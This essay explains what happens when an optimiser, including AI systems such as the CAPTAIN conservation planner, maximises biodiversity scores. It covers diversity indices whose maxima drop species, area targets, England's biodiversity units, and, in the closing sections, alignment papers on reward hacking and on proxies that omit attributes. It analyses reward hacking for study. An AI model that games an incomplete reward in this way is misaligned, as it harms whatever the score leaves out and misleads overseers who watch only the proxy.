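- Choose a q between 0 and 1 and take the best state for it. If one species there were more ordinary than another, moving a little of the total share from the more ordinary species to the less ordinary one would raise the score. That can't happen at a maximum, so all the species present must be equally ordinary, and the state has the same score at every q.
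- That state is also the best at any higher q. A rival's score can only stay level or fall as q rises, while the best state's score doesn't change.
- Repeating this with values of q closer and closer to 0 gives a sequence of best states. Some of them home in on a limit, and that limit is best at every q.

A state that is best at one value of q above 0 is therefore best at every value above 0, so a designer can solve the problem at whichever value is easiest.

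The theorem implies that a designer who dislikes the highest-scoring state cannot fix the problem by choosing another q. The designer has to change the table of similarities or limit the states the optimiser may choose.

The proof needs a symmetric table, in which species i is as similar to j as j is to i. Some published measures based on evolutionary trees correspond to asymmetric tables, for which the best state can depend on q.

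### When the best state leaves a species out

Suppose three species form a chain. The middle one has a similarity of 1 to each of its neighbours, and the two outer ones have a similarity of 0 to each other. If their shares are a, b and c, the index at q = 2 is 1/(1 − 2ac). The middle share b does not appear, so the middle species affects the score only by reducing the share left for the outer two. The index has a unique maximum of 2 at (1/2, 0, 1/2), compared with 1.29 for equal thirds. By the theorem, the same shares are best at every q.

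Leinster finds that, at infinite q, a mixture in which the two outer species are equally common scores exactly 1 as long as any members of the middle species remain, and 2 once they are gone. The score would therefore stay the same while the middle species declined from common to a single animal, then double when that animal died.

The same result holds when the similarity between different species is less extreme than 1. If the middle species has a similarity of 0.6 to each outer one, the highest-scoring state is still (1/2, 0, 1/2). The middle species is present at the maximum only if its similarity to each outer species is below 0.5.

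Leinster and Meckes give an exact condition for when this can't happen. For each species, find a weight w_i, such that for every row of the table

Z_i1 w₁ + Z_i2 w₂ + … = 1.

Every maximum keeps every species exactly when all these weights are positive and the table is *positive definite*, meaning that the sum of x_i Z_ij x_j over all pairs is positive for any list of numbers x that are not all zero. Standard software can check both conditions. When they hold, there is only one maximum, each species' best share is its weight divided by the sum of the weights, and that sum is the highest score. In the pond, the weights are 0.38 for each frog and 0.70 for the newt, so the highest score is 1.46. In the chain with similarities of 0.6, the weights are 1.43, −0.71 and 1.43, and the negative weight shows that the maximum leaves out the middle species.

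A table always passes if each species' similarities to all the others add up to less than 1. This is hard to achieve for a long list, since with 100 species the average similarity would have to be below about 0.01. A table also always passes if it comes from a taxonomic or evolutionary tree and no two different species have a similarity of 1. In such a table, the similarity between species i and k is at least as high as the lower of the similarities between i and j and between j and k. The chain breaks this rule because its outer species are both similar to the middle one but have no similarity to each other.

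Leinster and Meckes defend the result that losing a species can raise diversity, which they expect readers to find shocking. They imagine a forest of one oak species and ten pine species, all equally common. Adding an eleventh pine species makes the forest even more dominated by pine, so it is reasonable for diversity to fall, and removing that species must then raise it. They argue that anyone who objects is assuming that the distinction between two species is valuable in itself, and should reflect this by choosing low similarities between species.

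This is a fair account of what "diversity" could mean, but using it as a target moves the value judgement into the table, which has 4,950 pairs to fill in for 100 species. Even in a table that passes the test, a species can count for very little. If the pines have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and none to the oak, the maximum keeps all eleven pines at 5% each and the oak at 45%, and scores 2.222. The best possible score is 2.220 with ten pines and still 2.00 with only one. An optimiser with another reason to clear pines would lose very little by doing so.

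### Rao's quadratic entropy

Many ecologists use distances between species instead of similarities. The statistician C. R. Rao proposed an index in 1982 that averages the distance between two animals picked at random:

Q = sum over all pairs i, j of d_ij p_i p_j,

where d_ij is the distance between species i and j. If every pair of different species is at distance 1, this is the Simpson index that the reserve manager used. If the distances run from 0 to 1 and similarity is 1 minus distance, then Q ranks communities exactly as the Leinster–Cobbold index does at q = 2.

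Suppose three species of beetle are 10, 11 and 12 millimetres long, and a designer uses the difference in length as the distance between species, giving distances of 1, 1 and 2. If the species have equal shares, the score, Q, is 2 × (1 + 1 + 2)/9 = 8/9. If the middle species is gone and the other two have half each, Q is 2 × 2/4 = 1, the highest value possible. If each outer species has share s, Q is 4s(1 − s), which increases as s rises to 1/2, so every beetle moved out of the middle species raises the score.

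When the designer measures distance along a single trait, Q is highest when half the beetles belong to the shortest species and half to the longest. Each millimetre between those two lengths adds to Q twice the share of beetles below it times the share above it. That product is largest when the beetles are split evenly, and only this arrangement splits them evenly at every millimetre. So even with fifty species of different lengths, the maximum includes only two. Eguchi gives a four-species table in which the maximum likewise keeps only the two species furthest apart.

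Distances from a tree avoid the problem here too. In any three species, the two largest distances must be equal. A designer can check this by hand, and distances of 1, 1 and 2 fail the test. Leinster credits Pavoine, Ollier and Pontier (2005) with an earlier, indirect proof that tables of such distances give every species a positive weight. But a tree records ancestry, and a designer who cares about what species do in an ecosystem may want distances that no tree can reproduce.

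There may also be several best states. Pavoine and Bonsall (2009), in *Biological diversity*, showed that once the distances are fixed, quite different mixtures can maximise Q, even mixtures with no species in common. A simple case is a chain of four species, each fully similar to its neighbours and unlike the rest. An even split between the first and third species is a best state, and so is an even split between the second and fourth. Both score 2 on the Leinster–Cobbold index, so the index does not determine which of two entirely different reserves an optimiser should produce.

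### Comparing communities and limiting the choices

Ecologists could fairly reply that they built these indices to compare communities, and that nobody proposed using one as the target for an AI system that controls which species live where. Researchers have used the Leinster–Cobbold index to assess microbes, zooplankton and alpine plants, without removing species to raise the score. An index can be useful for that work even if its maximum is absurd, but, like Bocchi's argument, this defends the index as a measure and not as a target. Pavoine and Bonsall think the maximum is still worth studying because it clarifies what an index measures.

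Real managers face limits that put the absolute maximum out of reach, and the best mix they can reach depends on q. Suppose a reserve must hold 1,000 animals on 1,400 units of food a day, and its three species need 1, 2 and 9 units per animal. Without the food limit, equal numbers would maximise every Hill number above q = 0. With it, the best mix at q = 2 is 600, 400 and none of the hungriest species, while at q = 1 it is about 640, 354 and 6. At q = 1 or below, the first few animals of a missing species raise the score extremely steeply, so the best mix includes some of them. Above q = 1 the gain is modest, so the best mix may leave out a species that needs a lot of food.

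Eguchi derives the general solution for limits of this type, which fix the community's average value of some trait, such as drought tolerance. In an example with 101 species, the maximum at q = 2 leaves out roughly species 11 to 30, which have the highest trait values, while the maximum at q = 0.7 keeps every species. The two calculations use different fixed averages, 0.2 and 0.5, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of q, but the food example shows that changing q alone can have this effect.

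Eguchi also suggests comparing real communities with the constrained maximum. A community close to it may have reached the best mixture for its conditions, and one far from it may be under stress, for example from an invasive species. The comparison depends heavily on the constraint, since at q = 2 the maximising community in his example is missing about twenty species.

A designer can also add a limit to protect species directly. If every species in the three-species chain must make up at least 5% of the animals, the highest-scoring state becomes 47.5%, 5% and 47.5%. The middle species survives, but the optimiser holds it at exactly the minimum.

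Most limits are less simple, and Leinster and Meckes leave open how far their theorem holds under them. They also leave unsolved how best to raise a community's diversity from its current state with the resources to change it only a little, which may be the most practical version of the question. A designer therefore has to check the best state the optimiser can reach as well as the best state overall.

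Finding even the overall maximum can be hard. The general method solves a set of linear equations for every subset of species. For 25 species that is about 33 million subsets, which an ordinary laptop handled in a few seconds. For 100 species it is about 10³⁰. Leinster and Meckes show that the problem is NP-hard, so no method can solve every case in a reasonable time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Positive definite tables are much easier, because ordinary quadratic-programming software can solve the q = 2 problem and the theorem extends the answer to every other q. For other large tables, a designer may have to rely on a partial search, and failing to find a bad maximum that way is weak evidence that there isn't one.

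## What a conservation planner did when trained on one number

Calculations like these show what an optimiser would choose if it searched well. In *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2022) trained one and recorded what it chose. Their system, CAPTAIN, uses reinforcement learning to decide which land to protect. They trained it on three different rewards in the same kind of simulated world, so the results show how much the choice of reward matters when little else changes.

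### The simulated world

The simulated world is a grid of cells, each holding individuals of various species. Individuals die, others replace them, and species spread to neighbouring cells. Human disturbance, such as logging, increases over time. It reduces how many individuals a cell can hold and changes death rates, more for sensitive species than for hardy ones. The climate also warms, which favours species that tolerate heat.

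The agent acts as the policymaker. At each step it can protect one block of 25 cells if the remaining budget covers the price. Protection cuts disturbance in the block to a low level and keeps it there, but does not affect the climate. The designers can give all land the same price or make the price rise with disturbance.

The agent receives only a few figures for each block, such as how many of its species no protected block covers, how many rare species it has, and its price relative to the remaining budget. The figures don't include how sensitive each species is, though the agent can learn something about this from changes in abundance. A small neural network turns the figures into a probability of choosing each block. Training makes random changes to the network's settings, runs a full simulation with each variant, and moves the settings towards the variants that earned more reward.

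In the main version, the reward is the total value of the species that survive to the end of the simulation. If every species has the same value, this amounts to counting the surviving species (species richness). If the value is commercial, such as a timber price, a few species can account for most of the reward. In another version, the reward is the number of protected cells, regardless of which species live in them.

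Silvestro and colleagues ran 250 simulations for each objective. The budget stayed the same, but the species and the patterns of disturbance and climate change varied. For comparison, they ran a policy that chose blocks at random.

### What each reward produced

| What the reward measured | Result on that measure | Average effect on species, compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Species surviving | 26% more species protected | 26% more species protected |
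| Commercial value of surviving species | Smaller loss of value | 10.9% fewer species lost |
| Number of protected cells | 27.6% more cells | 13.6% more species lost |

The agent got better at maximising each reward it was trained on, but only the species reward reliably protected species. It did better than random choice in 97.2% of simulations.

The area result arose because the agent bought the cheapest cells. Suppose a quiet cell costs 1 and none of its species are in danger, while a cell next to a new road costs 3 and has five species that will die out without protection. With a budget of 12, an agent rewarded for area buys twelve quiet cells and saves no species, while an agent rewarded for surviving species buys four cells by the road and can save up to twenty. Whenever land under pressure costs more, an area reward favours the places where protection changes least.

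Silvestro and colleagues found that results varied so much between simulations that species losses under the value and area rewards were not significantly different from those under random choice. The 10.9% improvement and the 13.6% deterioration could therefore both be due to chance. The simulations don't establish that rewarding area harms species, although parts of the article read as if they did. They do support its conclusion that neither area nor commercial value should stand in for biodiversity, because a proxy that protects species no better than random choice is useless even if it does no harm.

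The choice of reward also seems to have mattered more than the quality of the data. The 26% figure comes from an agent that received a full count of every species at each step. The figure was 24.9% when the agent received only lists of which species were present, including errors typical of volunteer surveys, and 20% when it received one perfect survey at the start and none afterwards. A designer who can afford either better surveys or a better objective might therefore choose to improve the objective first, though designers rarely know exactly which species died out, as they do in a simulation.

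### How good the species reward was

It is less clear whether the species reward improved anything besides species. Silvestro and colleagues chart its effects on protected area, commercial value and phylogenetic diversity (the evolutionary history represented by the surviving species), but their text gives a figure only for species. They do report that the policy trained on commercial value did worse than the species policy on phylogenetic diversity and even on protected area, although neither reward measured those outcomes.

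The species policy also avoided the obvious mistake of protecting the blocks with the most species. In one simulation it chose ten blocks out of 100, including some with only a moderate number of species, and together they had more species than any of 10,000 random selections. A block with fewer species can be the better choice if its species aren't protected anywhere else.

The species that died out even under this policy tended to start with small ranges and populations and to have low or intermediate resilience to disturbance. Sensitive species survived if they were widespread and numerous, and species with small ranges survived if they were hardy. In the simulation above, the protected blocks covered 447 species but only 421 survived anywhere, so at least 26 died out despite having protected land. Silvestro and colleagues attribute the gap to climate change, which protection can't stop.

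A count of surviving species has the same weaknesses as species richness, but CAPTAIN can affect wildlife only by protecting land. It can't inflate richness the easiest way, by releasing a few animals of new species. The same reward would be much riskier for an agent that could move animals.

### A trial with real data from Madagascar

Silvestro and colleagues also applied CAPTAIN to a map of Madagascar with 22,394 squares, each five kilometres across, and 1,517 tree species found nowhere else. The budget allowed at most 10% of the squares to be protected. The target was to protect at least 10% of each species' range. Because the target applied to every species, protecting more of the common trees' ranges could not make up for leaving a rare tree unprotected.

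The comparison between CAPTAIN and Marxan, the most widely used software for planning reserves, covered 50 runs that varied which species were present in disturbed squares. CAPTAIN met the target for all species in 68% of the runs and Marxan in at most 2%. Half of the species had more than 22% of their range protected under CAPTAIN, compared with 14% under Marxan.

The comparison with Marxan has limits. CAPTAIN's developers ran it, and they had to set penalties to keep Marxan within a fixed budget because it normally looks for the cheapest way to meet a target. The tree ranges came from models, and each species' sensitivity was drawn at random. Nobody protected any land as a result, so the trial shows that CAPTAIN can solve the planning problem on a map, but not that the trees would survive.

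In *Identifying valuable forest habitats for conservation in north-western Germany*, Horn, Silvestro and colleagues (2026) used CAPTAIN to pick the most valuable 30% of forest sites in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, based on the habitats of ten bird species. They found that including the cost of giving up other uses of the land led to similarly strong results for the most endangered birds. Adding a second objective therefore doesn't always make results on the first much worse, although their short summary gives no figures.

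### A proposal to include local people

Many early protected areas displaced the people who lived there, and a planner that optimises only for species could recommend doing the same. In 2026 CAPTAIN's developers proposed a remedy, which Silvestro, Goria and colleagues describe in *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback*. It is a design for future work, and they report no trial of it.

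The new reward would add a term for local feedback to the existing reward, which is based on species and costs. A number α would set how much the feedback counts, and planners would vary it to see the trade-offs between the two terms. People could give feedback by choosing between two plans, marking sacred sites or hunting grounds on a map, or answering surveys that a language model would convert into numbers. CAPTAIN would then produce a new plan for people to comment on, and this would repeat until the result was acceptable.

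Local people often disagree among themselves, and the loudest or best connected can dominate a consultation. Silvestro and colleagues propose choosing the plan under which the worst-served group does best, known as a max-min rule. They reject a weighted average of how well each group does, even one with larger weights for groups that planners have historically ignored, because it reduces conflicting preferences to one score, and the plan with the best average may be a compromise that satisfies nobody.

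Suppose plan A scores 9, 9 and 1 with three groups and plan B scores 6, 5 and 5. A has the higher average, 6.3 against 5.3, but the max-min rule picks B because its worst-served group gets 5. Doubling the third group's weight would also put B ahead, by 5.25 to 5.0. But if A's scores with the first two groups rose to 10, A would lead again with 5.5, and the third group would still get 1. In a weighted average, a large enough gain for some groups can always offset a loss to another.

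Under the max-min rule, someone still has to choose α, which sets how much local opinion counts against species. The rule also needs the groups' scores to be comparable, which is hard to ensure when one group answers a survey and another draws on a map. Silvestro and colleagues accept that no plan can satisfy groups that disagree deeply. In that case, they would have the software return a set of acceptable plans for people to discuss.

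They suggest testing the software first on language models that play the parts of local officials and residents. This would show how the software handles contradictory feedback without wearing out real communities. They say these tests can't replace asking people, partly because the text that language models learn from contains little indigenous knowledge.

### Percentage targets for land and sea

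CAPTAIN's area reward resembles the 2020 percentage targets for protecting land and sea. Barnes and colleagues judged those targets by the range of ecosystems that the new protected areas represented. There is also evidence on whether those areas were placed where they could prevent damage.

Kuempel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying biases in marine‐protected‐area placement relative to abatable threats*, examined 232 marine regions and the threats there that a well-run protected area could stop, chiefly fishing. By 2013, countries had protected 9.0% of their national waters, but only about 21% of the protected area was in regions where such threats were above the median. High-threat regions had about 59% less protection than random placement would have given them. The bias was stronger for the strictest reserves, which gave low-threat regions 6.3 times as much protection as high-threat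 ones.

Among the countries the team compared, 13 of the 20 with the largest shares of protected waters placed their reserves significantly better than chance. The other seven, including the United States, Canada and China, did significantly worse than chance. So an area target allows poor placement but doesn't force it. Protecting waters that face little threat now can also help later if fishing fleets would otherwise have moved in, and a snapshot of current threats doesn't capture that benefit.

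Venter and colleagues calculated in *Targeting Global Protected Area Expansion for Imperiled Biodiversity* how different ways of meeting the 17% target for land would affect threatened birds, mammals and amphibians. Existing protected areas adequately covered only 15% of these species. Adding the cheapest land in each country was unlikely to help the rest, even if protection rose to 30% of all land. Spreading the new areas evenly across ecosystem types helped only a little and, according to *A Recipe for Achieving Aichi*, a summary of the study, raised the value of the farming given up by 450%.

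Choosing land to cover all 4,118 threatened species would cost about $42.5 billion a year in lost farming, roughly 750% more than choosing the cheapest land. But Venter and colleagues found plans that protect more threatened species than the cheapest plan at little extra cost. A government that looks only at area would have no reason to choose them, since they cost slightly more and protect the same area.

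Protected areas can still be useful. *Protecting endangered species in the USA requires both public and private land conservation* (2020) cites several studies in which well-managed, well-placed areas had more species and more individuals than unprotected land. Area is a reasonable measure of effort if the land is well placed and well managed. *Frontiers of protected areas versus forest exploitation* (2021) reports the criticism that officials judged an area's effectiveness by its staff, equipment and law enforcement instead of by what happened to its wildlife.

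The current international target is to conserve 30% of land and sea by 2030, again with conditions about representation and fair management. In their 2026 proposal, Silvestro and colleagues list the lack of working measures for those conditions as one of the target's shortcomings. Without such measures, the percentage could dominate decisions again.

### England's biodiversity units

Since early 2024, a policy called biodiversity net gain has required most new building projects in England to increase biodiversity by at least 10% and maintain the gain for 30 years. According to the National Audit Office's *Implementing statutory biodiversity net gain* (2024), the government bodies in charge use habitat as a proxy for biodiversity. Developers first create habitat on their own site, and can cover any shortfall by paying landowners who have improved land elsewhere.

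The metric is measured in biodiversity units. An existing habitat's units are its area multiplied by a score for its condition and a score for its distinctiveness, which is how rare and valuable that type of habitat is. Habitats that local plans favour get a bonus. For future habitats, the formula takes off 3.5% for each year they need to reach the intended condition, and more if they are difficult to create.

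Suppose a hectare of woodland would be worth 12 units but takes 30 years to mature, while a hectare of grassland would be worth 8 units and takes five years. Deducting only for the delay leaves about 4 units for the woodland and about 6.7 for the grassland. If both cost the same, a landowner selling units would plant grass.

Miles, Duffus and colleagues tested this with the real formula in *An influential biodiversity market may not direct investment towards habitats of national importance*. They took one hectare of cropland or poor grassland, the most common starting points in real projects, and calculated the change in units from converting it to 46 other habitats in various conditions. Conversions to grassland and scrub gained units more often than conversions to woodland and wetland. Converting cropland to lowland mixed deciduous woodland, a national priority habitat, lost units whatever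 the woodland's final condition. Of the 54 conversions from cropland that lost units, 49 would have gained them without the deductions for time and difficulty. They had no data on prices or costs, so they could not say which conversions were most profitable.

The deductions are meant to make it expensive to destroy an old wood, because a developer needs a much larger new wood to replace the lost units. Miles and colleagues conclude that the formula works well for discouraging this kind of damage. But landowners use the same number to decide what habitat to create, and the deductions discourage them from planting new woods.

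The market has developed much as the calculation suggests. *Early outcomes of England's new biodiversity offset market* (Duffus, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2026) covers all 84 sites that landowners registered in the market's first 16 months, a total of 2,819 hectares. A common grassland type called "other neutral grassland" made up 44% of the planned habitat. The plans would add 553 hectares of grassland but only 116 of woodland and 1 of wetland. Duffus and colleagues think the formula is a likely cause, since other neutral grassland and mixed scrub earn the most units per hectare on former cropland. But this grassland is also cheap and easy to create, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

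The grassland has some value because it adds to habitat types that protected areas cover poorly and, in good condition, counts towards a national target for wildlife-rich habitat. Developers had bought only about 2% of the registered land, so most of these habitats are still only planned and could change if demand does.

In *England's statutory biodiversity metric enhances plant, but not bird nor butterfly, biodiversity*, Marshall, Wade and colleagues (2024) tested whether units track wildlife at all. They scored 24 well-studied sites and compared the scores with long-term records of plants, birds and butterflies, using five measures for each group, including the number of species and the number of threatened species. Units were weakly related to most of the plant measures, and each extra unit was associated with about 1% more plant species. Units were not related to any of the bird or butterfly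 measures.

Only eight sites had bird records and only 13 had butterfly records, so the study could have missed a modest relationship. It also compared different places at one time rather than the same places before and after a project. Marshall and colleagues still expect a 10% gain in units to bring small benefits for plants and negligible ones for birds and butterflies, unless developers also take measures for particular species. *Building for nature* (2025), an overview from the University of Oxford, cites other studies that found units to be a poor guide to wider biodiversity.

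Natural England's official evaluation, the *Biodiversity Net Gain (BNG) Evaluation Report* (2026), is more positive. It draws on a survey, 14 focus groups and 30 interviews, and found that the system was running, developers were considering ecology earlier, and most of the people consulted were optimistic. It also found that builders had finished too few projects for anyone to assess the effect on wildlife. So far, the favourable evidence for the units is about how developers behave, and the evidence on birds and butterflies is discouraging.

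### What makes a biodiversity measure credible

Measures like these also have to work when the people reporting them want to look good. In *From Scalable Biodiversity Measurement to Credible Biodiversity Metrics*, Yu, Fassnacht and colleagues model a company that knows its own effect on nature and an auditor whose budget allows checking only some of the company's claims. They conclude that companies will report truthfully only if the measure meets four criteria.

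- It is cheap to apply each additional time, or auditors will check too rarely to worry anyone.
- It is precise, or a false report will look like ordinary measurement error.
- It contains enough information about the state of nature to convince regulators and investors that the reported effects are real.
- There are very few permitted measures, ideally one, so that companies can't pick whichever flatters them.

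The requirements for cost, precision and information follow from the model. Yu and colleagues argue separately and informally for the limit on the number of measures, because companies would choose from a longer list to their advantage. Stimpson and colleagues had the same worry about letting each company choose its own index.

The area of protected land does well on three of the four. It is cheap to measure, fairly precise and a single number, but it gives almost no information about whether any species is safer. England's units are also a single number, and a site visit is cheaper than counting every insect, but evidence from Marshall and colleagues suggests the units lack information about birds and butterflies. Auditing would not fix either problem, because a landowner who plants grassland and reports it honestly has done what the formula rewards.

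Yu and colleagues hope that satellite images, sound recorders, DNA samples and machine learning will soon map many species cheaply enough to audit. The maps would still have to be reduced to one or a few numbers, and they want a transparent political process to decide how. They compare their list with five requirements that zu Ermgassen and colleagues set out for nature markets, one of which is that the proxy must correlate with the outcome people want. Marshall and colleagues published their test of that correlation in the same year that England made its units compulsory.

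## Judging whether what the score leaves out will be harmed

England's units leave out birds and butterflies, but landowners who try to earn more units won't necessarily harm them. A new meadow might even help them by accident. An omission does damage when an optimiser can raise the score at the expense of whatever it omits. Several mathematical models show when this happens and how much damage it can do.

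### A score that covers part of what matters

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person who cares about many attributes of the world and an AI system whose reward covers only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but each uses up limited resources, and each has a lowest possible level. The system rearranges the world, within the resource limit, until its reward is as high as possible.

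Suppose a reserve looks after woodland birds, waders, amphibians and butterflies. Each group has a score for how well it is doing, and the reserve has enough land and staff for the four scores to total 8. The true objective, or utility, is the sum of the natural logarithms of the four scores, so an extra point helps a struggling group more than a thriving one. The surveyors count only birds, so the proxy is the sum of the logarithms for woodland birds and waders.

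| Woodland birds | Waders | Amphibians | Butterflies | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.00 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.72 | −1.88 |

The proxy rises at every step, but utility rises only until the four groups are equal, then falls back to where it started, and then collapses. Moving a little land from amphibians to waders always raises the proxy, but it helps the reserve only while the amphibians have the higher score. A manager who watched only the proxy could not tell that the first step helped and the last was ruinous.

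In this model, when the search settles on a best state for the proxy, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its lowest level. Neth repeats the proof in *Against Proxy Optimization*. If the amphibians were still above their lowest level, reducing them slightly would free land that the planner could give to the birds, which would raise the proxy. So the search would not yet have reached a best state.

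The proof holds even if the counted attributes have no value. A government might care only about birds but reward only habitat, because the two usually increase together. If both draw on the same budget, the birds still end up at their lowest level. Neth offers this as an explanation of why a correlation can vanish once people optimise one of the two quantities. He also points out that the result covers only the end of the search, not how soon the harm starts.

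### How far utility can fall

In the reserve, utility can fall without limit, because a logarithm heads towards minus infinity as a score approaches zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a general condition for losses of this kind. If we ignore the attributes' lowest levels for the moment, then for every level of utility, the states that the resources allow and that reach at least that level must form a *compact* set. Here that means the set includes its edges and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. When the condition holds, no attribute can keep falling while gains elsewhere hold utility up. The reserve meets the condition. For example, utility stays at 0 or above only if every group scores at least about 0.05, however well the others do.

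The condition holds exactly when optimising an incomplete proxy always eventually pushes utility down to any given level or lower, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

That proviso can change the outcome even when the proxy's formula stays the same. Suppose something outside the planner's control, such as a protected pond, stops amphibians and butterflies from falling below 1. The search then ends at (3, 3, 1, 1), where the reserve is as well off as at the start. If the lower limit is 0.5 instead, utility ends at 1.12, and if it is 0.01, utility ends at −6.44.

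One of Neth's two objections to the condition is that it doesn't establish that things will get worse overall, because whatever the proxy leaves out may reach its lowest possible level before the loss outweighs the gain. In his example, the true objective is the sum of two goods and the proxy is one of them. Optimising the proxy always ends at a utility of about 4.25, which is an improvement from a starting utility of 4 but a loss from 6.

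The condition also excludes any utility with a lower limit. Someone might reasonably think that a ruined reserve is very bad but only finitely bad. Compressing the reserve's utility into a range from 0 to 1, while keeping the ranking of its states, would break the condition, but the planner would still do exactly the same thing to the amphibians.

### Comparing the end of the search with today

One of Neth's two other conditions, *Minimal Balance*, requires every best state to keep at least one omitted attribute above its lowest level. If it holds, the state that maximises the proxy can't be a best state. It doesn't hold if, for example, a pound spent on the counted attribute always does more good than a pound spent on the omitted one. The best plan then puts all the money into the counted attribute, and maximising the proxy leads to the same plan, so it does no harm.

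*Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is above its lowest level today and every possible state in which that attribute is at its lowest level is worse than today's. Optimising the proxy then eventually does more harm than leaving things alone.

A designer can check this for the reserve. Suppose it starts at (1, 1, 3, 3), with a utility of 2.20, and the lowest possible score for amphibians is 0.1. If amphibians fell that far, utility would be at most about 0.60, reached by splitting the remaining 7.9 equally among the other three groups. This is below the starting utility, so Actual Balance holds and the proxy is dangerous. The same is true for any lowest amphibian score below about 0.6.

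A proxy that fails the test can still be harmful. When the lowest level is 0.8, the other groups could in principle make up for the loss of amphibians, so Actual Balance fails. But the proxy also pushes the butterflies down, and the search ends at a utility of 1.88, lower than at the start.

Neth also suggests a way to decide whether better measurement is worthwhile. The *ideal proxy loss* is the best achievable utility minus the utility at the proxy's maximum. In the reserve with a lowest level of 0.1, it is 2.77 − (−1.88), or about 4.66. Finding out how to optimise the true objective is worthwhile if the effort, measured in the same units, is less than this loss. The calculation needs an estimate of the true objective, and a rough one may have to do.

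### Two remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. One lets the reward refer to the full state of the world, so a designer could, for instance, penalise any change to amphibians and butterflies. At (1, 1, 3, 3) the planner could then do nothing useful, because it could only improve birds at the expense of the other groups. If the reserve gained enough land for the scores to total 10, the planner could move to (2, 2, 3, 3) and raise utility from 2.20 to 3.58. The penalty stops the planner from helping birds at the expense of the omitted groups, even when doing so would raise utility.

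The other remedy is to update the proxy as the search goes on. The designer works out each attribute's *sensitivity*, which is how much utility a little more of it would add, relative to the resources it uses. The next proxy covers the most and least sensitive attributes, while the others stay fixed. At (1, 1, 3, 3) the sensitivities are 1, 1, 1/3 and 1/3. A proxy covering woodland birds and amphibians would take the reserve to (2, 1, 2, 3). A second, covering waders and butterflies, would take it to (2, 2, 2, 2), the best state. If the compactness condition holds, the updates always lead to a best state.

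Neth objects that this requires the designer to measure every attribute, know how much each one matters in every state, and keep the ones the proxy omits constant, and that people who could do all that would seldom need a proxy. He makes a more modest suggestion, which is to stop when things seem to be getting worse and look for a better proxy. This requires only a sense of whether things are improving or worsening, but even that can be hard to judge when harm is slow to appear or has several causes.

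### Applying the model to wildlife indices

How well the model fits depends on the index. It closely fits an index that is a geometric mean of animal numbers, because the proxy in the reserve is, apart from a constant factor, the logarithm of such an index. The Living Planet Index covers only vertebrates, so a planner told to raise something like it on limited land would have a reason to take land from insects and plants.

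The proof assumes that every cut in an omitted attribute frees resources for the counted ones, but this can fail because vertebrates eat insects and plants. Suppose the waders eat amphibians, and their score can't exceed three times the amphibians' score. The state that maximises the proxy is then (4, 3, 1, 0). The planner protects the amphibians because the waders need them, and gives up the butterflies, which no bird in this example depends on. So a designer should ask whether each omitted thing competes with the counted things or supports them. Even if it supports them, it is protected only up to the level they need.

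Hill numbers fit the model badly because the model requires a proxy that rises whenever anything it counts increases, and culling a common species can raise a Hill number. Hill numbers leave out the total number of animals, but maximising them doesn't drive that total to its minimum. The state the planner reaches depends on which changes are easy to make, and shooting common birds such as starlings is usually easier than breeding rare ones such as shrikes.

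Limiting how much the planner can change also limits how much it can harm anything the score leaves out. For example, the worst CAPTAIN could do to a species its reward ignored was to leave it unprotected.

A small limit on how much the planner may change each score protects omitted things much better when those things start in good shape. With a limit of 0.2 and a reserve that starts at (2, 2, 2, 2), utility falls from 2.77 to 2.75, and doubling the limit roughly quadruples the loss. If the reserve starts at (3, 3, 1, 1), the same limit of 0.2 allows utility to fall from 2.20 to 1.88, about sixteen times the loss from (2, 2, 2, 2).

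### Proxies that put two policies in the wrong order

The resource model assumes a particular kind of conflict between the score and what it omits. A more general test is whether a proxy can ever rank the worse of two policies higher. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2022) calls two rewards *hackable*, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains a policy A with a higher expected total than policy B under one reward and a lower expected total than B under the other. Otherwise the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

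A proxy is unhackable for uninteresting reasons in two cases. A *trivial* reward gives every policy the same total, so it provides no reason to choose one policy over another. *Equivalent* rewards rank all policies identically, as a reward and its double do. The useful question is whether a simpler proxy that fits neither case could still be safe.

Suppose the reserve's options are doing nothing, planting a hedge and digging a pond, with true values of 0, 1 and 2. A cruder proxy scores them 0, 1 and 1 because it doesn't distinguish between the two improvements. If the planner must pick one of the three plans, this proxy is unhackable, because it ties the hedge with the pond but never ranks a worse plan above a better one.

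If the planner can randomise, it could dig the pond nine times in ten and otherwise do nothing. This policy has an expected true value of 1.8 and an expected proxy of 0.9, while always planting the hedge gives 1 on both. The hedge scores higher on the proxy but lower on true value, so the two rewards are hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies includes some policy and every policy sufficiently close to it, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one reward is trivial or the two are equivalent.

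A policy's expected total reward is the sum, over every situation and action, of the reward there times how often the policy gets there, with later visits usually counting for less. We can therefore treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are these visit counts, and each reward as a direction, with policies further along it scoring higher. If two rewards have different directions, some small step goes forwards along one and backwards along the other. Any set of policies with room to step in every direction therefore contains a pair that the two rewards rank in opposite order.

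For a finite list of policies, any true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it, provided the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a single line. The original proof used this condition without stating it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (May 2026) identified the omission and explains why the condition is needed. Suppose the list contains only "never plant the hedge", "plant it half the time" and "always plant it". Any reward must rise along that list, fall along it or stay level, so a proxy can only be equivalent, reversed or trivial. The correction is minor, since few real lists look like this.

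These results are easy to overstate. The 2022 paper's abstract gives a short version, that two rewards can be unhackable over all random policies only if one of them is constant. Read literally, this leaves out equivalent rewards. The claim that every imperfect proxy will be hacked goes much further, because the theorem shows only that a wrongly ordered pair of policies exists, not that training will ever find it.

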